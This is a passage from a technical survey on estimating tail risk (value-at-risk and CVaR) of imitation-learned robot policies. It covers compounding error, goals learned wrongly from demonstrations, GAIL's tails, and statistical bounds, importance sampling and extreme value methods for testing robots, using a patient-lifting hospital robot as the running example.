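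For continuous actions, the worst case is much worse than quadratic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the physical system is stable, so that the effect of any push dies out by itself, and the demonstrator is smooth and perfectly consistent. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either demonstrator, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well makes one of the two unstable. When they simulated a system of this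 kind, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Exponential error growth also tends to split runs into successes and failures, with little in between. Suppose errors grow by 5% per step and a gripper tolerates 10 millimetres. A run that starts with an error of 0.1 millimetres reaches the limit after about 95 steps, and one that starts with 0.01 millimetres reaches it after about 142. If the task takes 120 steps, the first run fails and the second succeeds with a final error of 3.5 millimetres. A robot's camera would not distinguish the two starting errors, yet the runs fall into different clusters of cost, and VaR jumps between such clusters.

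Real robots often avoid this worst case. The walker studied by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and its performance did not worsen in longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid the problem, including sufficiently varied recordings and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunking helps. If a robot in a stable system carries out eight actions without looking, the errors fade during those actions, whereas a policy that reacts at every step can keep feeding its own errors back into the motion. If the effect of each disturbance shrinks by a tenth per step and every action is off by 0.1 millimetres, the total error never exceeds 1 millimetre. Many robot arms meet the stability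 condition because a fast low-level controller steers the hand to whatever position the policy commands.

A walking humanoid is an unstable system. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such systems, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some of the recordings, so that the data include corrections. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the demonstrator, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable. Adding noise is easy with an artificial demonstrator, but no hospital will disturb a nurse's movements while she is holding a patient.

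### Hazards missing from the demonstrations

An event outside the robot can set off a bad run without any error by the robot. If a patient faints in 1% of lifts, the chance that 50 recordings contain no faint is 61%, and it takes about 300 recordings to bring that chance down to 5%. A robot that has never seen a faint may go on lifting as though the patient's legs still carried part of his weight. A replay of the run shows the trouble starting at the moment of the faint.

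Recording one faint may improve the policy only slightly. Suppose the 50 recordings last a minute each and the nurse deals with the faint in two seconds. Those two seconds make up less than 0.1% of the training data, so a policy that ignores them has almost the same average error as one that handles them well. GAIL's trial runs do not help either unless the engineers programmed a fainting patient into the simulator. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not rule out this failure, because it allows a share of roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$ of runs to go wrong, and a hazard too rare to appear in $n$ recordings can fall well within that share.

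Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary demonstrations may never show the directions in which errors grow fastest, because the demonstrator is so skilled. For example, an experienced nurse braces a patient before he slips, so her recordings contain no slips. A robot trained on those recordings braces him slightly less well, so it will have to deal with slips. The tail of the demonstrator's loss distribution is therefore a poor guide to what the robot will encounter.

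### A goal that fits only where the nurse worked

Suppose a robot learns to move patients from bed to chair from recordings in which the chair is always to the right of the bed. The recordings fit two goals equally well, "seat the patient in the chair" and "put the patient down one metre to the right". In two of the ward's 50 rooms, the chair is on the left. In those rooms, a robot that has learned the second goal sets the patient down on the floor, as smoothly and gently as always. A replay shows neither drift nor an outside event, and a monitor that detects hesitant or jerky movements would not sound an alarm.

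The robot has the same wrong goal in all 50 rooms but causes harm in only two. Even a thousand more recordings from ordinary rooms would fit both goals, while a single recording from a room with the chair on the left would fit only the correct one. Cloning has the same problem even though it uses no explicit goal, because a network that predicts the nurse's movements from the position of the bed fits the recordings as well as one that uses the position of the chair.

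The 0.95-VaR can miss this whether it is computed on the trajectory cost or on the policy loss. Suppose a patient on the floor counts as a loss of 30 and a patient in the chair as 0. If the nurse meant the chair and the robot works equally often in every room, 4% of its runs have a loss of 30, so the 0.95-VaR of the trajectory cost is 0. The policy loss is the average over rooms, $0.04 \times 30 = 1.2$. Even if the recordings leave the two goals equally probable, the 0.95-VaR of the policy loss is therefore only 1.2, which could be mistaken for slight clumsiness. The 0.95-CVaR of the trajectory cost is 24, but one can compute it only after considering the chair as a possible goal.

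### Why matching average behaviour leaves the tail free

GAIL partly protects against compounding error because it penalises drift in the robot's own trial runs. But the occupancy measure that it matches pools all runs, so it loses track of which states and actions occurred together in one run.

Lacotte and colleagues worked out how much room this leaves. They measure the distance between two occupancy measures by the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far one has to move it. Suppose training has brought the robot within a distance $\delta$ of the demonstrator, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between their CVaRs that is still possible, over all tasks, policies and cost functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then

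$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

At the 0.95 level, the gap in the tail can be 20 times the distance that training has achieved.

An example with a single action proves the point for $\delta = 1$. A demonstrator always puts a cup down exactly on a mark, and the cost is the distance from the mark in centimetres. One robot hits the mark in 95% of runs and misses by 20 centimetres in the other 5%. Another misses by 1 centimetre every time.

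| | Demonstrator | Strays by 20 in 5% of runs | Strays by 1 in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $W$ from demonstrator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95-VaR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95-CVaR | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Minimising $W$ in training gives no basis for choosing between the two robots. The 0.95-VaR ranks the one with the rare accidents as better, as with policy B.

Standard GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. In this example, that divergence is an even weaker constraint, because it depends on how often the robot goes where the demonstrator never does, but not on how far it strays. With a perfect classifier, a robot that strays 200 centimetres in 5% of runs gets the same score as one that strays 20 centimetres equally often.

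Would a perfect match solve the problem? If the demonstrator's choice depends only on the current state, it would, since the occupancy measure then determines the policy:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_{\pi}(s,a')}$$

People also remember what they have just done. Suppose a nurse has to shift her grip once during each lift, and is equally likely to do it in the first half or the second. Each shift jolts the patient and adds 1 to the cost. A robot without memory can match how often she shifts her grip in each half by shifting its own with probability one half in each. Both then have a mean cost of 1. But the nurse's cost is always 1, while a quarter of the robot's lifts have two jolts, so her 0.95-VaR is 1 and the robot's is 2.

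### Measured tails of GAIL policies

Santara and colleagues measured the difference on five simulated tasks. Their demonstrators were policies that other researchers had trained with the true reward function. They ran each demonstrator and each GAIL policy 50 times and computed VaR and CVaR at the 0.9 level. On every task except Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, the robots earn rewards for moving forward, so the costs are negative and a figure closer to zero is worse.

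| Task | VaR, demonstrator | VaR, GAIL | CVaR, demonstrator | CVaR, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.9 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −2,675 | −1,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,357 | −2,221 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −2,311 | −3,359 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −4,591 | −1,299 |

On Humanoid, 90% of the demonstrator's runs earned at least 9,840, while for GAIL that figure was 2,641. On Walker, the two VaRs are nearly equal and the demonstrator has the worse CVaR. But each CVaR is the average of only the worst five of 50 runs, so a single run that earned nothing instead of 5,400 would lower it by 1,080, about the size of the gap between the two CVaRs.

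A policy can have a worse VaR without a heavier tail if it does worse in every run. This seems to be the case in Reacher, where Santara and colleagues plotted the costs of 250 GAIL runs and found no heavy tail.

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails. This did not surprise them, because these simulated tasks are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy's choice of actions. Santara and colleagues report one figure per task with no measure of spread, so their table does not show how much the result would change if they trained the policy again.

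Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks so that there would be some risk to study. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, some pushes in one direction had a random strength of up to eight times normal. On Pendulum, the motor sometimes turned harder than commanded. On Hopper and Walker, they added noise only to the costs. The table gives GAIL's shortfall against the demonstrator at the 0.7 level, averaged over ten training runs and the last 100 policies of each.

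| Task | Noise affects | Gap in mean | Gap in VaR | Gap in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | motion | 37 | 150 | 185 |
| Pendulum | motion | 745 | 1,144 | 1,094 |
| Hopper | cost only | 668 | 553 | 677 |
| Walker | cost only | 1,109 | 1,201 | 1,099 |

The theory allows a learned policy to nearly match the demonstrator on average but do much worse in rare cases, and this happened on CartPole. GAIL's mean reward was 296, against the demonstrator's 333, but in the worst 30% of runs GAIL averaged 109 and the demonstrator 294. These figures imply that GAIL did better in the other 70%, averaging about 376 against 350. The demonstrator had been trained to have a good CVaR, so it gave up some reward in ordinary runs to avoid terrible ones, and GAIL copied little of this caution.

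On Hopper and Walker, GAIL fell short of the demonstrator by about as much in the tail as on average, so it was a worse policy but not a riskier one. Compounding error could explain the difference between the tasks, because noise in the motion, unlike noise in the costs, can push a robot into unfamiliar states. But four tasks are too few to establish that, and on Pendulum the gap was large both on average and in the tail.

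The choice of policy also mattered. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the best ten of the last 100 policies on CartPole, choosing them separately for each measure, the gap in CVaR fell from 185 to 36. Policies from neighbouring rounds of the same training run can evidently have very different tails, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. The original finding still shows that GAIL can have a much heavier tail than its average suggests, particularly if the demonstrator was careful. But the claim that it usually does rests on measurements that a second group could not reproduce with the same code.

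### Averaging between two valid actions, and the failures of current policies

Many newer robot policies are clones again, but they produce their actions differently. A traditional clone uses regression. It predicts a single action and is trained to minimise the squared error, which is smallest when it predicts the average of what the demonstrators did. Suppose an arm has to reach past a lamp, and half of the recordings go round it to the left and half to the right. The average path runs into the lamp, so the robot crashes in a familiar state by doing something that no demonstrator did. This will happen rarely if most objects on the table have only one sensible route.

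Diffusion policies start with random noise and refine it into an action over several steps, and flow policies work in a similar way. Because different noise can lead to different actions, both can represent two routes without mixing them. Many roboticists credited this ability for the policies' success. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* by comparing flow policies with regression policies that used the same neural networks on 28 benchmarks. The comparison included a version of $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on 130 tasks. $\pi_0$ is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Regression did about as well almost everywhere and fell clearly behind on only a handful of tasks that demand high precision.

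Pan and colleagues also looked for separate routes in states chosen because demonstrators could reasonably go either way, and found a single cluster of actions each time. They then drew 64 actions from the flow policy and executed their mean. Performance fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task called Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion. They call these differences minor, which is true for the mean, but for the tail a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would mean three times as many failures, if it is not just chance.

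*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T, a task in which the robot can go round a T-shaped block clockwise or anticlockwise, and ran each policy 50 times. Eight used only one direction, and each policy's preferred direction accounted for 97.6% of its runs on average across all ten. The diffusion method itself does not cause this preference, because a version that computed its actions directly from the recordings, without a trained network, used both directions about equally often.

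These policies mostly avoid crashing into the lamp by learning only one of the two routes. That is harmless while the remaining route is clear, but if someone leaves a cup in the way, the robot may lack the alternative that its demonstrators had. The direction a policy preferred also varied with its random training seed. Two robots trained on the same recordings can therefore fail in different situations, and we may learn little about one by testing the other.

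The clearest failures in the study by Pan and colleagues are on Tool-Hang, where flow policies succeeded in 78% of runs and regression policies in 58%, averaged over three network designs and three training runs each. To rule out the possibility that regression did worse because it averages differing human actions, they recorded new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. With these demonstrations, the success rates were 72% and 64%. Pan and colleagues stress that a gap remains, but it shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation between the human demonstrations may have caused part of it. The new recordings may also have differed in other ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. They attribute the gap to flow policies choosing more plausible actions when an observation lies outside the training data. In a task with tight tolerances, a slight misalignment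 is enough to produce such an observation.

Success rates like these give little information about the tail. The failure rates, 22% and 42%, are both above 5%, so if all failures cost the same, both policies have a 0.95-VaR and a 0.95-CVaR equal to the cost of a failure. Their tails differ only if their failures differ in cost, for example if one policy misses the hook and the other bends the frame. To compare the tails, an engineer has to record the cost of every failed run as well as the number of failures.

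## Estimating value-at-risk from test runs

Suppose the hospital has agreed on a cost for everything that can go wrong in a lift and has bought a weighted dummy that the robot can lift as often as needed. Because the cost function is known, the task is to measure aleatoric risk. The hospital wants to estimate the 0.9-VaR of the trajectory cost and has time for 50 lifts.

### An upper bound from sorted costs

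The engineers first write down the test conditions, such as the dummy's weight, its starting positions and how often it slumps, and fix the number of lifts. They draw the conditions for each lift at random, independently of the other lifts. They then sort the 50 costs from lowest to highest, $X_{(1)} \le \dots \le X_{(50)}$. The natural estimate of the 0.9-VaR is the 45th cost, the smallest cost that at least 90% of the lifts do not exceed.

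This estimate is too low more often than not. Each run costs less than the true VaR with probability at most $\alpha$. The $k$-th smallest cost is below the VaR only if at least $k$ of the $N$ runs are. Let $\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha)$ be the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. Then

$$P\big(X_{(k)} \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha) \le k-1\big)$$

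with equality if costs vary continuously. For 50 runs and $\alpha = 0.9$, the right-hand side has these values:

| Cost used as the bound | Probability that it is at least the 0.9-VaR |
|---|---|
| 45th | 38% |
| 46th | 57% |
| 47th | 75% |
| 48th | 89% |
| 49th | 97% |
| 50th | 99.5% |

For 95% confidence, the hospital takes the smallest $k$ that reaches 95%, which is 49. If the 49th cost is 12, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of lifts cost 12 or less. The 95% confidence means that if many hospitals ran this test on the same robot, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true VaR.

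By the same reasoning, the 41st cost is a 95% lower bound, and the gap between the 41st and 49th costs shows how uncertain an estimate from 50 runs is. Santara and colleagues also used 50 runs to measure the 0.9-VaRs for GAIL, so their values are just as uncertain.

Brown and Niekum use the same kind of upper bound, but their printed formula is off by one rank. Their sum allows up to $j$ samples below the VaR, where it should stop at $j-1$. After replacing the binomial distribution with a normal one, they arrive at

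$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\rceil$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For 50 runs this gives the 48th cost, whose true confidence is 89%. With the sum corrected, the last term becomes $+\tfrac12$ and the formula gives the 49th. The slip hardly matters when a computer can draw thousands of samples. With 10,000 samples at the 0.95 level, it lowers the confidence by about half a percentage point.

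### How many runs a level requires

The most cautious choice is the largest cost in the test. It falls short of the VaR only if every run does, so its confidence is at least $1-\alpha^N$. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, state this result and build on it to verify a simulated team of three robots that must reach their goals without colliding. If $1-\alpha^N$ is below 95%, no cost in the test can serve as a 95% bound for every possible distribution of costs. The number of runs therefore limits the level:

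| Level $\alpha$ | Runs needed to use the largest cost | Runs needed to use the second-largest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With the smaller number of runs, if the dummy falls even once, the bound equals the loss assigned to a fall. With the larger number, the dummy can fall in one run without raising the bound to that level.

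Few hardware tests are this long. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people must reset the scene after each trial and large policies compute their actions slowly. At 95% confidence, the largest cost in 10 trials bounds the VaR only up to the 0.74 level, and the largest in 50 trials only up to 0.94. Fifty perfect lifts therefore do not support any claim about the 0.95-VaR at that confidence.

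If a lift and the reset after it take five minutes, 299 lifts take 25 hours and 2,995 take about six working weeks. The level of 0.99995 that the hospital needed for falls would take about 60,000 lifts without a fall, or almost seven months of testing day and night.

A bound can also be correct but too high to be useful. Policy B, which costs 9 in 96% of lifts and 30 in the rest, has a 0.9-VaR of 9. In 60% of tests with 50 lifts, however, it drops the dummy at least twice, so the bound, which is the 49th-lowest cost, is 30. With 200 lifts, the bound would be 9 in more than 90% of tests.

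The hospital has to choose $\alpha$ before it looks at the costs. If it wants to choose later, it needs a bound for all levels at once, which Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues provide in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024). In terms of costs, the share of runs above any given cost is at most the observed share plus a margin. At confidence $1-\delta$, a simple version of the margin is

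$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

and Vincent and colleagues use a slightly smaller one. For 50 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.17, so there is no bound on the VaR at any level above 0.83. To reach the 0.95 level takes about 600 runs instead of 59, and the 0.99 level about 15,000 instead of 299. That is a high price for the freedom to choose the level afterwards.

### Why CVaR is harder to estimate

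At the 0.9 level, the CVaR estimated from 50 runs is the average of the worst five. Policy B's true CVaR is 17.4, but the estimate is 9 in the 13% of tests with no drops, 13.2 in the 27% with one drop, and at least 21.6 in the 32% with three or more.

More basically, the CVaR has no upper confidence bound without a further assumption. Suppose one lift in 10,000 has a cost of $M$. In 99.5% of tests with 50 lifts, no such lift occurs, so the recorded costs contain no information about $M$. Yet these lifts contribute $M/1{,}000$ to the 0.9-CVaR, so any bound the engineers calculate from the recorded costs is too low if $M$ is large enough. The VaR does not have this problem, because such rare lifts shift the quantile level by only a hundredth of a percentage point, however high their cost.

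One remedy is a known cap $u$ on the cost of a run. Let $X_{(N)}$ be the largest observed cost and $\varepsilon = 1-0.05^{1/N}$. With 95% confidence, no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all runs costs more than $X_{(N)}$. If we charge all of these at the cap and the rest of the tail at $X_{(N)}$, we get

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon\,u + (1-\alpha-\varepsilon)\,X_{(N)}}{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{if } \varepsilon \le 1-\alpha$$

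Akella and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the mean and extend it to a family of coherent risk measures. The table gives the bound on the 0.9-CVaR if the largest observed cost is 12.

| Runs | Part of the tail charged at the cap | Bound if $u=30$ | Bound if $u=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 22.5 | 1,750 |
| 299 | 10% | 13.8 | 310 |
| 2,995 | 1% | 12.2 | 42 |

With 50 runs, the bound depends mostly on the cap. If the designers set the cost of a fall at 3,000 instead of 30, the bound rises almost eightyfold, even though the robot and the test are unchanged. The cap is uncontroversial in a simulated benchmark, where the number of steps is fixed and the cost per step is limited, but on a ward it depends on how bad the designers judge the worst injury to be.

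Even with very many runs, this bound stays too high because it assigns the largest observed cost to the tail. The bound based on the margin for the whole distribution does approach the true CVaR, because it assigns the cap to only a share $\varepsilon$ of runs and the observed costs to the rest of the tail. But that margin shrinks slowly. After 299 runs, the bound still assigns the cap to 71% of the tail, and with 50 runs it equals the cap.

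### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in use, and weights each run to undo the change. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of the run's conditions in use divided by their probability in the test. The estimated share of runs with a cost above $z$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[X_i > z]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[X_i>z]$ is 1 if the cost of run $i$ exceeds $z$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated VaR is the smallest $z$ for which this share is at most $1-\alpha$.

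Suppose patients faint in 1% of lifts, and the robot drops half of those who faint and nobody else. A test of 1,000 ordinary lifts produces five drops on average, and the standard error of the drop rate is almost half the rate itself. If the engineers make the simulated patient faint in half of the lifts, they weight each drop by $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and the standard error falls to about 5% of the rate. A test of ordinary lifts would need about 66 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

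The gain depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. If the robot also drops one in a thousand patients who do not faint, the factor falls from 66 to about 3. If the engineer had made the patient faint in 99% of lifts for this robot, each ordinary lift would have a weight of 99, and the test would need about 16 times as many runs as one without importance sampling. Using about half of the runs for ordinary conditions is safer because it keeps every weight at 2 or below.

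The engineers also have to know how often patients faint. If the true rate is 2%, the estimated drop rate is half what it should be, and more runs will not correct it. The bound from sorted costs also does not apply to runs of unequal weight, so to get a guarantee they would have to bound the risk separately for fainting patients and for others, then combine the two bounds.

### Extreme value theory

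Another approach fits a curve to the bad runs and extends it to worse ones. In the version that Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) use in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, the analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and looks at the excesses, the amounts by which costs exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

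$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u) \approx \Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. Both follow from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the observed excesses:

$$\xi = \frac{S^2-\bar Y^2}{2S^2}, \qquad \sigma = \bar Y\,\frac{S^2+\bar Y^2}{2S^2}$$

With $s = P(X>u)/(1-\alpha)$, the estimate of CVaR is

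$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big)$$

and if $\xi=0$, the fraction $(s^\xi-1)/\xi$ becomes $\ln s$. The formula requires $\xi<1$, since otherwise the tail has no finite mean, and estimating $\xi$ from the variance requires $\xi<1/2$.

Suppose 50 out of 500 simulated lifts cost more than 20, by 4 on average. The result then depends on how much the excesses vary:

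| Variance of the excesses | $\xi$ | 0.99-CVaR | 0.999-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 35.2 | 51.7 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 37.3 | 63.7 |

At the 0.99 level the estimates differ by about an eighth, but at 0.999 the highest is one and a half times the lowest. The variance of 50 excesses depends heavily on the largest few, so two tests of the same robot could easily fall into different rows. A lower threshold would supply more excesses, but they may no longer follow the curve. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and use the plain average of the worst runs if none passes. They warn that passing does not prove the curve is right.

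They apply the method to financial hedging, training a trading policy on the estimated CVaR. This policy lost less in extreme market scenarios than one trained on the plain average, and the two behaved similarly in normal conditions. However, a robot's costs often fall into clusters. If the 50 high-cost lifts are all jolts, the fitted curve describes harder jolts but not falls. The method is more plausible for a cost such as the peak force on a joint.

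### Tail-influence sampling

A complete run spends most of its steps in harmless states. In a simulator that can start from any state, an evaluator can instead draw the next cost and state for any state-action pair she chooses. She uses these draws to estimate the probabilities of each pair's next cost and state, then works backwards from the last step to compute the distribution of the total cost. She has to decide how many draws to make for each pair.

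Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, derive a score for this. The tail influence $\sigma_g$ of a pair $g$ is the standard deviation of the effect that one draw has on the final CVaR estimate, summed over all the steps at which the pair can occur. If the pair gets a share $w_g$ of $N$ draws, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g}$$

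and it is smallest when the shares are proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two pairs with influences 9 and 1, a split of 90% to 10% gives an error of $100/N$, compared with $164/N$ for an equal split. Nobody knows the influences in advance, so a pilot round with equal shares estimates them. The main round then follows the estimates, apart from a small share that it spreads evenly.

On CliffWalking, a small grid world with slippery ground beside a cliff, this reduced the mean squared error of the 0.9-CVaR by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total number of steps. It also did 41% better than dividing the draws according to how often the policy visits each pair. On this task and an inventory problem, it needed a quarter to half as many simulated steps as complete runs to reach the same accuracy.

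The method's weak point is that if the pilot happens to contain no bad outcome for a dangerous pair, the main round samples that pair too little. In tests on chains of language-model calls that review an answer, the plain method had larger errors than equal shares for two of six models. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the tail-influence shares with shares based on visits, which resembles keeping half of the runs ordinary in importance sampling. Averaging reduced the error to less than a tenth of the error with equal shares for all six models, but it does not help if both sets of shares give the same pair too few runs.

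They also show when a special method for the tail is unnecessary. If more than a share $\alpha$ of runs has the lowest possible cost $c_{\min}$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]-\alpha\,c_{\min}}{1-\alpha}$$

For policy B at the 0.95 level, this is $(9.84 - 0.95\times 9)/0.05 = 25.8$, as before. So if a robot nearly always succeeds at the same cost, its CVaR depends only on its mean cost, and the best way to divide the draws is the same for estimating either one.

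The guarantees require a finite list of states and actions, and a level at which the VaR does not jump. For policy B, it jumps at 0.96. The guarantees apply in the limit of many draws and describe the average error, so they don't provide an upper confidence bound. A robot that acts on camera images has no finite list of states, and a physical robot cannot be put back into the middle of a fall.

### Tests of imitation policies on real robots

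Many laboratories record only whether each trial succeeded. The binomial distribution then bounds the failure rate. If $N$ runs contain no failure, the 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/N}$, or roughly $3/N$. For example, *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) reports no collisions in 60 simulated runs of a planner that steers a wheeled robot among moving obstacles, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the collision rate. Sixty runs are just enough for a claim about the 0.95-VaR, which needs 59.

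Vincent and colleagues tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It had learned from recordings with nothing else on the table. With new non-red objects in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 64% on the success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound was 3.5%. If every success has a lower cost than every failure, the first bound implies that the VaR at levels up to 0.64 is no more than the cost of a success.

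They also checked in simulation whether such bounds hold. For each of five policies, they computed 100 bounds on the success rate, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the success rate in 1,000 runs. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, against a target of 95%. Estimates without a safety margin were too optimistic about half the time.

Looking at results as they come in can invalidate a test. Suppose a robot exceeds the cost limit in 5% of lifts, and the hospital will approve it if it completes 59 lifts without exceeding the limit. The robot has a 4.9% chance of passing. If the hospital starts again after each failed test, the chance rises to 14% with three attempts and 39% with ten.

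Engineers can safely check the results before testing ends if they plan the checks in advance. Snyder and colleagues divide the permitted probability of error among the checks before testing starts. The hospital could allow 2.5% for each of two checks. It would approve the robot after 72 lifts if none exceeded the limit. Otherwise, it would continue to 110 lifts and approve the robot if only one of the 110 exceeded the limit. The total probability of wrongly approving a robot whose 0.95-VaR is above the limit would then be at most 5%.

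Snyder and colleagues designed a test that compares the success rates of two policies and can reach a decision after any pair of trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. In a towel-folding task, one policy had a success rate of 56% after 50 trials, and a longer-trained version had 92%. The test needed 19 to 23 trials of each to reach a decision, depending on the maximum set beforehand. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, the test reached no decision.

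Comparing two policies takes more runs when failures are rare. If one policy fails in 4% of runs and the other in 1%, the usual approximation gives about 330 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

### How test results mislead

Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and engineers want to deploy the one that did best in the test. Suppose 20 checkpoints all exceed the limit in 6% of lifts, so each has a 0.95-VaR above it. A single checkpoint has a 2.6% chance of staying within the limit for 59 lifts, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 41%. If the engineers report that checkpoint with its 59 clean lifts, the claimed 95% confidence is false. They can instead choose a checkpoint with one set of runs and then test it with 59 new ones, or they can test each checkpoint at 99.75% confidence, which takes 117 lifts per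 checkpoint, or 2,340 in all.

Runs can also be less independent than they look. In the towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues used five starting positions ten times each. This is reasonable for comparing two policies on those positions, but poor for finding rare positions where a policy fails. If a robot fails from 10% of starting positions, a test with five random positions will include none of them 59% of the time, however often the engineers repeat each one. With fifty different random positions, that falls to 0.5%. Vincent and colleagues also warn against changes during a test, such as lighting that shifts as the sun sets.

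A simulator makes thousands of runs practical, but it may leave out the events that cause the worst ones. For the robot that drops half of the patients who faint, the real 0.999-VaR is the cost of a drop. In a simulator without fainting, 2,995 runs could give a low upper bound on the 0.999-VaR with 95% confidence, and that bound would be correct for the simulator but too low for the real robot. A hardware test of normal size, such as 50 lifts, would probably not expose the error, because it has a 78% chance of containing no such drop. The engineers are more likely to find the error by asking nurses what goes wrong on the ward and checking whether the simulator includes those events.

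The results of even a good test on the real robot apply only to the conditions it sampled. When Snyder and colleagues replaced a white towel and a short blue mug with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the success rate of a policy that wipes up spills fell from 80% to 28%. It is hard to guess which changes matter. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, a policy that picks up a can did much worse after they made the can lime green and the floor beige, while a policy that lifts a cube still did well with a blue cube.

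A comparison between planners can also reverse when conditions change. In Han and Zhu's simulated bottlenecks, their planner never collided, while their imitation of DWA, a standard planner, collided in every run. On a public benchmark designed by others, the maintained version of DWA reached the goal more often than their planner. The better implementation of DWA may explain part of the reversal, but a hospital that had seen only the first test would have confidently chosen the planner that did worse on the second.

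## Estimating value-at-risk when the demonstrator's goal is unknown

Every method in the previous section needs a cost for each run, but often nobody can supply one. Suppose the robot comes from the factory with a policy for the average patient, and the hospital wants to use it to lift a man with a rare back injury. An experienced nurse can lift him safely, but she could not write down how she weighs the strain on his spine against the time he spends off the bed. A companion paper by Brown and Niekum, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), addresses a similar case. In this example, its method would need only the nurse's demonstrations and a model or simulator of how the robot and patient move. The method estimates the VaR of the policy loss, which is a measure of epistemic risk.

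### From demonstrations to a quantile of the policy loss

The engineers first choose features, such as the load on the spine and the speed of the lift, for the weighted sum $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$, which leaves only the weights $w$ unknown.

To learn about the weights from her actions, the engineers need an assumption about how her actions depend on her goal. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally under $R$ from then on. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes that she chooses $a$ with probability

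$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

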